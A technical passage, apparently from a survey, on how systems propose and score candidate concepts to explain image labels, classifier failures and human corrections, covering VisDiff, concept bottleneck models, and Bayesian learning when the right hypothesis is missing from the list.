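| Gemma 4 31B | 0.605 | 0.671 | 0.625 | 0.658 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.584 | 0.617 | 0.552 | 0.660 |

Ogata and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models have trouble finding the right set of hypotheses for themselves. A hint that one attribute is enough produced gains of 0.172 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.156 for Gemini 4 Argon, but these gains overstate the problem because the hint also resolves a real ambiguity. If the positive example is a striped, woolly cat and the negative example is a striped, woolly dog, the dog rules out "striped", "woolly" and "striped and woolly", but leaves "cat", "striped cat", "woolly cat"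 and "striped, woolly cat". A smooth, spotted cat shows the concept only if the answer is "cat". Even a model that listed all four possibilities could not determine which was correct without the hint.

A test that named the three kinds of attribute without saying how many define the concept would separate the two effects. The closest test gave the public models only a hint that some set of attributes defined the concept and that the negative examples ruled others out. The hint raised the scores of the three models in the table by 0.023 to 0.039. Giving them the full vocabulary of shapes, textures and patterns did not consistently raise scores more than the hint did.

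The separate calls are better evidence that listing can improve, since they reveal nothing about the answer. They raised the three models' scores by 0.053 to 0.142 compared with the examples alone, and worked better than the hint for two of the three. However, listing attributes one at a time may itself favour concepts with a single attribute.

Another experiment helps to show whether a model's errors come from describing the images or from inferring the concept. InternVL3.5-38B scored 0.681 when it worked from its own descriptions of the images' attributes and 0.959 when the researchers supplied correct ones, so most of its errors came from its descriptions. Qwen3-VL-32B rose only from 0.714 to 0.777, so it mainly had trouble inferring the concept, even from correct attributes. Both models scored 1.000 when the researchers supplied the rule. In a pipeline like VisDiff's, both kinds of error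 would occur in the proposer. A better captioning model might reduce the description errors, and a better language model might reduce the inference errors.

A version of the same test used only CLIP's image vectors, with no text. An image counted as showing the concept if its vector was more similar to the positive example's than, on average, to the negative examples'. CLIP scored 0.721 when shape defined the concept, 0.561 for texture and 0.541 for pattern. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, had similar scores, so captions are unlikely to be the main cause of the lower texture and pattern scores. The test used no proposer, so the lower scores came from the similarity measure, which mostly follows shape regardless of the labels. Only a probe could show whether CLIP's vectors also contain texture and pattern.

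Ogata and colleagues also used photographs of 297 newly described species, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. With examples alone, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975 when the negative examples came from the same phylum, a very broad group, and 0.757 when they came from the same genus. The separate calls hardly changed Qwen3-VL-32B's genus-level score, from 0.722 to 0.723; careful elimination doesn't help if the model never detects the small marking that sets a species apart.

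### Candidates drawn from captions

A proposer that works from captions can suggest only what the captions mention or imply. *CaptionQA* measured what captions leave out with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. GPT-5 answered about 98 percent correctly from the images, but a language model given only GPT-5's detailed captions scored about 90 percent. The loss was about 5 points for product pages, 11 for everyday photographs and 14 for scenes meant for robots.

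Very short captions scored only 47 to 61 percent, depending on the model that wrote them. Even these scores overstate how useful the captions were, because the answer "cannot answer from the caption" earns slightly more credit than a guess would on average. With four options, a caption with no useful information could score 30 percent.

Asking for detail recovered most of the loss. Captions averaging 317 words did nearly as well as captions averaging 471. But when the researchers gave the captioning models a list of aspects to cover, scores fell in 23 of 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average. The models tended to go through the list item by item and write little about each. Naming a few kinds of attribute, as the Gavagai hint does, may therefore steer a proposer better than giving it a long checklist.

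VisDiff's BLIP-2 captions average 41 characters, or about eight words. To test the whole system, Dunlap and colleagues built 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For each of 150 of these pairs, GPT-4 wrote two phrases, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, and a web search supplied 100 images for each phrase. VisDiff's first suggestion scored 0.88 on easy pairs, 0.75 on medium pairs and 0.61 on hard pairs, with half credit for partial matches. The best of its top five suggestions scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.80, in the same order.

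Replacing one part at a time shows how much the results depend on the scorer. Every row of this table uses BLIP-2 with GPT-4 as the proposer and gives scores for the hard pairs.

| Scorer | First suggestion | Best of top five |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| None, GPT-4's own order | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes or no for each image | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Vicuna-1.5, yes or no for each caption | 0.31 | 0.61 |

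Both yes-or-no scorers did worse than no scorer. They demoted correct suggestions that GPT-4 had already placed near the top. Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its continuous scores, which can capture small differences that a yes-or-no answer misses. The comparison used a weak multimodal model from 2023, so it is not a reason to prefer CLIP to current multimodal models.

VisDiff sometimes fails to propose the right difference and sometimes ranks differences badly. It missed the difference between cupcakes with buttercream and cupcakes with fondant because BLIP-2's captions were too generic, so the proposer didn't list it. The proposer did list "a plant to the left of the couch", but CLIP tended to rank such phrases too low. CLIP also ranked "images of seagulls in flight" above the more accurate "birds in flight", because a few very high scores can raise the AUROC of an overly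 specific phrase.

Replacing BLIP-2's captions with LLaVA-1.5's, which were almost ten times as long, barely changed VisDiff's results. This seems to conflict with CaptionQA because the two tests require different information from captions. VisDiff's image sets came from search phrases, which resemble short captions, so short captions usually mention the difference. The 187 pairs also include almost no differences in position or size. Dunlap and colleagues note that a search for a cat to the left of a dog often returns pictures with the cat on the right. A top-five score of 0.80 is therefore little evidence about performance on the concepts that CLIP handles worst.

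### Differences that few images show

Truetsch and colleagues tested the driving version of VisDiff on harder images. They built 60 pairs from the annotations of driving datasets, with differences as subtle as a parked car versus a stopped car with its driver inside. When the proposer received captions, the first suggestion scored 0.60 and the best of the top five scored 0.83. When it received the images directly, the scores were 0.56 and 0.78. Captions had clearly worked better than images in most of the 2023 comparisons, but newer models accept many images at once, and the two methods now perform about equally well. With both methods, the gap of more than 0.20 between the two scores arose because the scorer did not always rank the right answer first when it was on the list.

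Another 80 pairs in the same benchmark are less informative about the system's scorer, SigLIP 2. The researchers chose images for these pairs by their CLIP similarity to a keyword and discarded sets with too many errors. This process would have excluded most concepts that CLIP cannot recognise, and SigLIP 2 is a dual encoder like CLIP.

In all these pairs, most of the images show the difference. Truetsch and colleagues diluted some of the sets with images from a third set. Accuracy held steady until about half of the images were unrelated, then fell quickly, and no method could reliably find very rare differences.

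Both parts of the system contribute to this. The proposer's random sample may contain no example of a rare concept, as with the ambulances in nuImages, and a single example hardly looks like a pattern. The scorer has trouble even if the concept gets onto the list. Suppose that a share $c$ of the "yes" images show it and none of the "no" images do. If a perfect scorer ranks those images first and orders the rest at random, the AUROC is

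$$c\times 1 + (1-c)\times 0.5 = 0.5 + \frac{c}{2}.$$

At $c = 0.01$ this is 0.505, which an irrelevant candidate could easily exceed by chance.

Weak signals can still be real if there are enough images. When Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, the top eight suggestions included "people wearing work vests" and "people wearing t-shirts". Some of the eight had AUROCs of only about 0.54, but the researchers found support for all of them in the dataset's annotations or in public statistics. A feature that appears in 8 percent of the Singapore images and none of the Boston images would have an AUROC of 0.54 even with a perfect scorer.

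A separate scorer also helps to reject differences that aren't there. The researchers tried a version in which one model processed 100 images from each set and ranked its own suggestions. When they shuffled the two sets together so that no real difference remained, the model still output the original difference 35 percent of the time. It apparently detected that the images fell into two groups but didn't test whether those groups matched the sets.

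### Describing where a classifier fails

Similar systems look for the kinds of images that a classifier or object detector gets wrong. In effect, the labels are "correct" and "wrong", and the intended concept is whatever the failures have in common. Researchers call such a group of failures an *error slice*.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates hypotheses in two ways. In one, a language model reads only a description of the task and suggests situations that might cause errors, such as a bicycle at night. In the other, a multimodal model describes regions of sampled images, and a language model turns recurring features into hypotheses. The same multimodal model then scores how well each hypothesis fits each region, and the system keeps those for which errors become more frequent as the score rises.

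To test GH-ESD, three experts examined the mistakes of several object detectors and defined 21 error slices, including dumpsters that look like trucks and bicycles partly hidden by a person. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, which covered 90 percent of the experts' slices, and 74 percent of the hypotheses were relevant to a slice. HiBug2, an earlier system that combines tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded", produced 3,666 combinations, which covered 71 percent of the slices, and 36 percent of the combinations were relevant. Tags can show that a bicycle is hidden, but they do not easily express what is hiding it or what an object resembles, so HiBug2's proposer missed those concepts.

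The researchers replaced the detectors' predictions with correct answers everywhere outside the 21 slices, so the test could not count any fault that the experts had missed. The recall of 0.90 therefore doesn't estimate how many of a detector's real faults the system would find. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the hypotheses and also judged whether they matched the slices. Zhang and colleagues say that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

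The scorer failed to identify some slices that the proposers had found. On average, 73 percent of the ten regions that best matched each slice belonged to it, and the 10 percent of slices missing from the hypotheses could explain only part of that shortfall. The figure was 62 percent with only the hypotheses from general knowledge and 21 percent with only those from the images. General knowledge may do so well because the experts' slices describe familiar difficulties, which a language model can guess without looking at any images. A fault specific to one dataset would be harder to guess.

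*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) relies more heavily on text. The system subtracts the average vector of the images a classifier got wrong from the average vector of those it got right, then retrieves the captions or medical reports closest to that difference. A language model reads this text, without seeing the images, and suggests features the classifier may depend on. The system uses similarity scores from a CLIP-type model to divide the images into those with and without each feature, and compares the classifier's error rates on the two groups. On chest X-rays, it found that a classifier detected a collapsed lung in about 98 percent of patients with a chest tube and 31 percent of those without one.

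LADDER also found a spatial shortcut. In a synthetic dataset, one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red box, and the language model suggested that the classifier relied on this arrangement. It could do so because the captions stated the arrangement, and Ghosh and colleagues list this dependence on captions as a limitation. Even with such captions, a scorer based on CLIP's similarity might fail to confirm the suggestion on photographs, because CLIP distinguishes left from right poorly.

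People make mistakes at this task too. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) asked 15 people with some training in machine learning to look at groups of 20 images and describe where an object detector failed. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, chose some of the groups by looking for similar images with many errors, and other groups were random samples of errors. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its average for that kind of object.

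Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 73 percent were correct for Domino's groups, 49 percent for PlaneSpot's and 35 percent for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60 percent were correct. An algorithm that looks for errors may select the few broccoli-on-pizza pictures that the detector got wrong and leave out many that it got right.

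In this study, people proposed the descriptions, and many described the examples well but not the detector. Scoring the descriptions on new images exposed these errors. However, this check may have excluded some concepts that CLIP handles badly, because the researchers used CLIP to find images that fitted each description and dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions for lack of enough matches.

The three people who saw each of the algorithms' groups all gave equivalent descriptions only 25 percent of the time. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this disagreement could be useful if a team discusses several explanations. Pooling several people's suggestions would also make a candidate list longer and more varied, which is also the aim of sampling a model repeatedly.

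### Candidates that an image cannot confirm

Some suggestions are unusable no matter how good the scorer is. GPT-4 once gave VisDiff the candidate "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", which describes the captions instead of the images. A language model that writes the concepts for a concept bottleneck model from class names alone can make a related mistake. Asked how to recognise a nightingale, it might list the bird's song, which a photograph can't show.

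The error in such cases comes from the proposer, but the scorer's results can hide it. CLIP still scores every photograph for "a bird with a melodious song". If small brown birds score higher than gulls, the phrase may separate the two sets well and appear to explain the label. Kazmierczak and colleagues found a similar effect even with parts that a photograph can show, such as beaks. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a candidate is usable. Before the scorer ranks the candidates, someone should remove those that an image could not show.

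A language model can list the right concept even when the images don't show it, if other records contain it. Ghosh and colleagues gave LADDER's language model the patient records and file headers for a set of mammograms. It suggested that the classifier depended on the patient's age and on how the file encoded brightness. The researchers tested these suggestions against the records, without using CLIP. The classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10 points between the two brightness formats.

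## What learners do when the intended concept is not on the list

Suppose again that a person labels photographs "yes" when the cup is to the left of the plate, and that no candidate on the list mentions position. There are 50 photographs with each label. "Kitchen" matches 80 of the 100 labels and "window" matches 70. An algorithm that has to choose from the list will pick "kitchen". Whether its output gives any warning depends on how it handles the possibility that every candidate is wrong.

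### Growing surer of a wrong candidate

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate, multiplies it by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed labels, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To allow for labelling mistakes, let each candidate give probability 0.9 to the label it predicts and 0.1 to the other. With equal priors, the odds of "kitchen" against "window" are

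$$\frac{0.9^{80}\times 0.1^{20}}{0.9^{70}\times 0.1^{30}} = 9^{10} \approx 3.5\ \text{billion to one}.$$

Yet "kitchen" is wrong about one photograph in five. Another 100 photographs with the same match rates would raise the odds to $9^{20}$, about 12 billion billion to one, but the error rate would stay the same.

The general result is old. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the learner's probability ends up on a limited set of candidates even when none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much larger families of candidates. The probability gathers near the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

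$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the true distribution of the data and $p_\theta$ is the candidate's. This is the average amount by which the truth outpredicts the candidate, in log probability. In the example, the closest candidate is simply the one that matches the most labels. That closeness holds only for photographs like the labelled ones, and a new collection with fewer kitchens could put another candidate ahead.

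Berk also showed that the set can contain more than one candidate, in which case the learner's probabilities need not settle. Suppose two wrong candidates are equally good in the long run. Each photograph on which they disagree multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of one or the other, as if by a coin toss. After 100 such photographs, one candidate will typically be ahead by about 10 photographs, which again gives odds of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one, even though the two are equally good. The favourite may change as more photographs come in.

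The odds compare candidates only with each other, so a user should also check how well the winner fits. If the person meant "kitchen" and made mistakes 10 percent of the time, "kitchen" would match about 90 of the 100 labels, and it would match 80 or fewer only about once in 500 tries. But many learners estimate the error rate from the data. Given 80 matches, such a learner would estimate a rate of 20 percent, which makes the fit look normal, and would treat the person as having meant "kitchen" and been careless. Asking for the same labels again some weeks later would help distinguish carelessness from a concept missing from the list, because careless mistakes would mostly fall on different photographs the second time.

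### Leaving room for "something else"

An obvious fix is to add a candidate that stands for everything the list leaves out. Philosophers of science call it the *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that all the available theories are false. When evidence lowers the probability of one theory, the probability it loses is spread over the remaining candidates. If the catch-all has some probability of its own, part of that goes to the catch-all instead of to the other theories on the list.

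"Something else" makes no definite predictions, so it is unclear what probability it should assign to the labels. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to each, as for a coin toss. The labels then favor it over "window" by about 1,260 to one, but they favor "kitchen" over it by about 2.8 million to one. Even a learner that began 99 percent sure the answer was missing would end up giving that possibility a probability of about 0.004 percent. With these numbers, any wrong candidate that matches more than about 73 percent of the labels will eventually become more probable than "something else."

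The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a broader case for taking the catch-all seriously in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. He criticizes *eliminative inference*, which means accepting a hypothesis because its competitors have failed. This is reliable only if all the likely competitors were considered. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised the same worry earlier, asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, 2022). Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their successors accepted. He treats this record as evidence about present and future science in every domain (*Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, 2025).

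Stanford accepts that eliminative inference often works in ordinary life, where people can usually think of the relevant possibilities. This may or may not hold for candidate lists, but tests with known answers can measure how often a proposer leaves the right one out, so there is no need to argue from the history of science. If a proposer misses the answer on a fifth of comparable problems, 20 percent is a sensible prior for the catch-all, though the coin-toss calculation shows why a good prior isn't enough.

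### A foot shape that nobody listed

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a concept bottleneck model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers wrote the rule that assigns the types, so they know exactly which concept is missing and can measure the effect of each omission.

The rule gives a robot 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It subtracts 3 for knees and 2 for elbows. A robot with more than 16.5 points is almost always a Glorp, and one with fewer is almost always a Drent. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures contain only six of them. The test pictures contain all ten in equal numbers, so 40 percent of the test robots have foot shapes that are not in the training pictures.

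One version of the model uses the right concept, whether the feet are pointy or flat. Another uses the concepts that annotators would list after looking at the training pictures, with a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes. All six are false for a robot with a new foot shape. Two such robots might both have a closed mouth, a round head and no other features that affect the score, except that one has pointy feet and the other has flat feet. The pointy-footed robot gets 20 points and is a Glorp, while the flat-footed one gets 12 and is a Drent. The annotators' list describes both robots identically, so any rule that uses only this list will misclassify one of them.

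With every listed concept corrected to its true value, the model with the annotators' list was right on 77 percent of robots with unseen feet and 92 percent of the others. The model with the right foot concept got 91 and 93 percent. An ordinary neural network trained directly on the labels got 88 percent overall. Even with these corrections, the model with the annotators' list was still about 2 points below that, and the model with the right foot concept was about 4 points above.

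The better list was also incomplete, because it left out elbows. A model given every feature would reach about 99 percent. Elbows account for far fewer points than feet, so an omission does more harm when the missing concept decides the label more often.

### Why richer models did not recover the foot shape

Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three models that pass extra information from the picture to the final prediction, and so could in principle have used the feet without a concept for them. None did better than the ordinary network did with concepts from the annotators' list. Because the researchers knew what was missing, they could find out why each model did no better.

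A concept embedding model represents each concept by a learned vector instead of a single number. Its vectors contained information about the unseen foot shapes, since a probe trained on robots with those feet could tell pointy from flat at least 99 percent of the time. But a probe trained on the six familiar shapes scored between 30 and 90 percent on the unseen ones over four training runs. Experience with the familiar shapes did not reveal how to read the information, which makes it an unread concept. This model still did better than the others, reaching about 88 percent after corrections.

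The probabilistic model's failure had more to do with how it handles corrections. When a person corrects a concept, the model replaces the vector it computed from the picture with a stored one for "present" or "absent". It learns the stored vectors by matching them to its own concept detector. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the detector cannot make out the robots' knees, so the two stored vectors for knees are nearly identical. Correcting the knees therefore removes information from the picture and adds almost none.

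The energy-based model uses a single encoding of the picture for both the concepts and the label, and training it on an incomplete list of concepts damaged that encoding. When the researchers trained the model without the concepts, accuracy before any corrections rose by about 8 points on both familiar and unseen feet. An incomplete list can therefore do harm even when the model can use information outside it.

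### Why true values made CLIP-based models worse

Many practitioners have no human concept labels, so they use automatic ones. Skirzyński and colleagues applied the CLIP-based method from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) to the robots, then corrected the concepts with their true values. The table gives the accuracy of the basic model with each list. The last three rows use the label-free method.

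| Concepts | Before correction (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointy or flat feet, and six others | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| Annotators' list | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| Annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 |

Correcting the robots' concept scores to their true values lowered accuracy with all three automatic lists, in one case to nearly the level of guessing. The cause is leakage, which means that a concept's score also carries information about other features. Suppose the score for a certain foot shape is 0.23 on one robot and 0.26 on another. Both scores mean "absent", but the difference between them, which might come from the antennae or the shape of the head, can affect the final rule's prediction. A correction sets both scores to the same value and removes that information.

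To test this explanation, the researchers "corrected" each model with its own answers by rounding every concept score to yes or no, which changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse. On the annotators' list labelled by CLIP, rounding lowered performance on the affected robots by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 when the corrections used the true values. On the other two automatic lists, both kinds of correction lowered performance by the same amount, 7.8 points on one list and 5.2 on the other. Rounding did not lower the basic model's performance when its concept labels were accurate.

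The effect also appeared on real photographs. For 25 species of birds, correcting all the concepts lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8 to 44.5 percent, but raised the accuracy of a model with human concept labels from 39.6 to 70.6 percent. This comparison comes from one training run. For skin lesions, correcting all the concepts raised accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 percent with clinicians' concepts and changed it from 69.7 to 68.8 percent with automatic concepts.

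Leakage can therefore hide the omission of a concept, especially because CLIP's score for a part of an object also depends on the kind of object it belongs to. Passing only yes-or-no values to the final rule prevents this, and may reduce performance only slightly. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, models with this restriction lost between 0.3 and 1.3 points on three image datasets. If a model loses much more than that, it was probably relying on leakage rather than on its named concepts.

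### A robot that misreads a push

Systems that learn goals from people face the same problem. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup past a person, who pushes the arm away because she wants it farther from her. The robot's list of things she might care about does not include distance from people. It does include distance from the table, and her push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot concludes that she wants the cup kept low.

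The robot plans its path by minimising a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as distance to the table. Let $\Phi_R$ hold the feature totals of the path it had planned and $\Phi_H$ those of the path after the push. A standard learner changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,(\Phi_H - \Phi_R),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the push lowers the total distance to the table by 3 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.3, and the robot's next plan will pass closer to the table.

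Bobu and colleagues add a check based on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push down, and a mostly sideways push is a wasteful way to lower it. The robot therefore computes $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. Take $k = 7$ and a push with a squared effort of 10. If a push of 9.5 would have done the same job, $\hat\beta$ is 7. If a push of 1 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.4, and the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and shrinks the change in the weights accordingly.

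In a test of this check, 12 people each corrected the robot on four tasks. On the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the check brought its path significantly closer to the one the person was teaching. On the other two it made no difference. Participants reported less unintended learning with the check, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on understanding what they wanted. The method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it does not teach the robot what the person meant. It also needed examples of relevant and irrelevant pushes to convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability, so it may be less accurate for omissions unlike those in the examples.

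### When a wrong hypothesis explains the input too well

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm along the whole path. The robot estimates the weights $\theta$ together with a confidence $\beta$, using

$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x')}}.$$

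Here $x$ is the demonstrated path, and the sum runs over 1,500 sample paths. When $\beta$ is large, the person almost always picks a path with a low cost. When $\beta$ is zero, every path is equally likely whatever the weights are, so the robot learns nothing about them from the demonstration. If the most plausible $\beta$ is low for every possible set of weights, the robot can raise an alarm.

In one test, 12 people guided a cup to a table while keeping it away from a laptop. Distance from the laptop was one of the robot's features, and ten of the demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the features, confidence was low for all weights, as the researchers had hoped.

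The alarm failed when the people started from a different position, although the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some people's paths around their own bodies also happened to stay well clear of the laptop, and from such a path the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. Other people took a shorter path without regard to the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low for those paths. Confidence was also low when all 12 demonstrations were combined, though slightly higher for the laptop than for the alternatives. Variety in the demonstrations exposed the missing feature, as it would in photographs where kitchens and cup positions vary separately.

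The robot also raised false alarms. It measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup to table height immediately, but people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked too poor to interpret even though the right feature was on the list, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the feature clearly.

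Bobu and colleagues point out that detection gets harder as the set of hypotheses grows, because something in a large set is more likely to fit. The same problem affects longer candidate lists. If 500 irrelevant candidates each match a label half the time, about three will match at least 16 of 20 labels by luck. More labels would soon eliminate those three, but not "kitchen", because its match with the labels isn't due to luck.

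### Giving the model an unnamed channel

One remedy is to let the model also use information that no listed concept covers. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that such designs exist because the list limits the accuracy of a model that predicts from its concepts alone. The extra channel that carries this information, often called a residual, is a catch-all that can make predictions because it learns from the labels.

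With a residual, correcting a concept may no longer change the answer, because the residual can still carry the old information. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by modelling concepts and residual variables together. For example, if a concept and a residual variable both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the expected residual by 1. If the covariance is zero, the correction leaves the expected residual unchanged. The training also penalises wrong predictions made after all the listed concepts have been corrected. To imitate incomplete lists, the researchers cut one set of bird concepts from 112 to 22 and one set of animal concepts from 85 to 9. The paper reports better predictions than competing models on such lists, with corrections still effective.

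That test removes names from the list but keeps the training pictures, so the residual can still learn whatever the removed names described. The robots with unseen feet are a harder case because both the name and the examples were missing, and the concept embedding model's extra capacity did not make up for their absence.

A residual also helps show how much the named concepts leave out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model whose internal state is the sum of concept contributions and a residual. Removing the residual lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, from about 0.36 to 0.31. The concepts' measured share of the contributions rose to 100 percent, but only because nothing else could contribute. A candidate list without a catch-all has the same defect, since its probabilities add up to 1 however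 bad the candidates are.

For a candidate list, a simple version of this remedy is to train a probe on the image vectors and compare its accuracy with that of the best named candidate on new photographs. If the probe gets 95 percent and "kitchen" gets 80, the list is missing something. The comparison can reveal a concept that the proposer left out or that the similarity score doesn't capture, but only if the image vectors still encode it. For "cup left of plate" with two freely moving objects, a probe on CLIP's pooled vector would probably do little better than "kitchen", and the user would get no warning. A probe on patch features, or on the features of an encoder trained on the task itself, would work better.

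### Searching for the missing concept

A residual can show that something is missing, but it has no name. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, look for one. They train a classifier whose features line up with CLIP's, so that the weight vector $v$ for each class lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. They then approximate $v$ with the text vectors $t_i$ of the concepts on the list and keep what is left over:

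$$R = v - \sum_i \alpha_i t_i.$$

The method searches a large vocabulary for the text vector whose direction is closest to $R$ or to its opposite. It adds that concept to the list, subtracts the concept's contribution from $R$, and repeats until $R$ is small.

This method works only if the missing concept's text vector points in the correct direction, so it depends on the same representation that may have caused the omission. For left and right, the probing studies found that the difference between the image vectors was almost perpendicular to the difference between the caption vectors. A leftover that recorded the cup's position would therefore match the correct caption no better than it would match many unrelated words.

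A small final $R$ is also weak evidence that the search found the right concept. Some combination of text vectors will reproduce any leftover exactly if there are as many independent vectors as the space has dimensions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that countless combinations would work, most of them meaningless. Testing the new concepts on photographs not used in the search would be a better check than the size of $R$.

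Asking a language model for more candidates avoids the search through text vectors, but later filtering can undo the benefit. Oikarinen and colleagues filter GPT-3's suggestions before training. They delete phrases longer than 30 characters, which would exclude "an object that provides a place to sleep". They also delete concepts that no training image activates strongly in CLIP, so a concept that CLIP fails to recognise is removed even if the images show it. Finally, they delete any concept whose text vector has a cosine above 0.9 with one already on the list. Captions with swapped nouns are typically 0.225 apart in CLIP, a cosine of about 0.97. The filter averages CLIP's cosine with that of a second text encoder, which may separate such captions better, but it could well keep "cup left of plate" and discard "plate left of cup" as a duplicate.

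### Asking someone who can see the difference

The person who supplied the labels knows what they meant by them and can explain it without relying on CLIP. The most useful photographs to show this person are the ones the leading candidate misclassifies, which in the example are ten "yes" photographs without a kitchen and ten "no" photographs with one. The person can immediately say that the labels were about the cup's position.

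*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more. In the worst simulated cases, the robot came to favour the opposite of what the person wanted. A system that offers only "kitchen", "window" and "plate" may make a similar mistake by treating the least bad option as the one the person intended. A "none of these" button lets the person reject the whole list, and a text box lets them add the missing concept.

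The blind spots return when a model replaces the person making corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert and from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both sources were right about 80 percent of the time, but the expert's answers recovered 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections and Gemini's only 11 percent. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, while Gemini was at chance on the robots' knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, accuracy with one correction per robot and the better concept list rose from 83.9 to 88.5 percent with Gemini's corrections and fell from 88.6 to 84.0 percent with the expert's.

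After the person names the relation, the system still has to find it in new photographs. This requires a patch-based method or a recent multimodal model instead of CLIP's similarity score.

### Acting before the question is settled

Sometimes the system has to act before anyone can answer. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot that minimises its expected cost over all the hypotheses it still considers possible:

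$$\min_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[C_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $C_\theta(x)$ is the cost of path $x$ under weights $\theta$. This protects the person when the right hypothesis is among those in the average, as it was in the CoinRun experiment, where one of the two candidate rewards was for getting the coin. It offers no such protection when the right one is missing. A robot that averages over efficiency, the table and the laptop may pass right next to the person, because none of those costs rises when it does.

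Referring uncertain cases to a person has a similar weakness. After 100 labels, the learner in the cup example puts nearly all its probability on "kitchen", so its confidence in every prediction is about 0.9. A rule that refers photographs when confidence is below 0.85 would refer none of them, although one prediction in five is wrong.

A fixed fallback does not depend on the list in this way. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that cannot explain a correction should either ignore it and continue as planned or stop and ask, depending on the task. Freedman and colleagues recommend a safe default policy whenever a person does something the robot's model had treated as impossible. The equivalent for a classifier is to send all photographs to a person until some candidate predicts the person's labels on new photographs as well as the person's own repeated labels do. A scorer that misapplies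 the intended concept can delay the end of this fallback but cannot easily end it too early, because the standard comes from the person. The new photographs have to differ from the first set, or "kitchen" will predict their labels as well as it did before.
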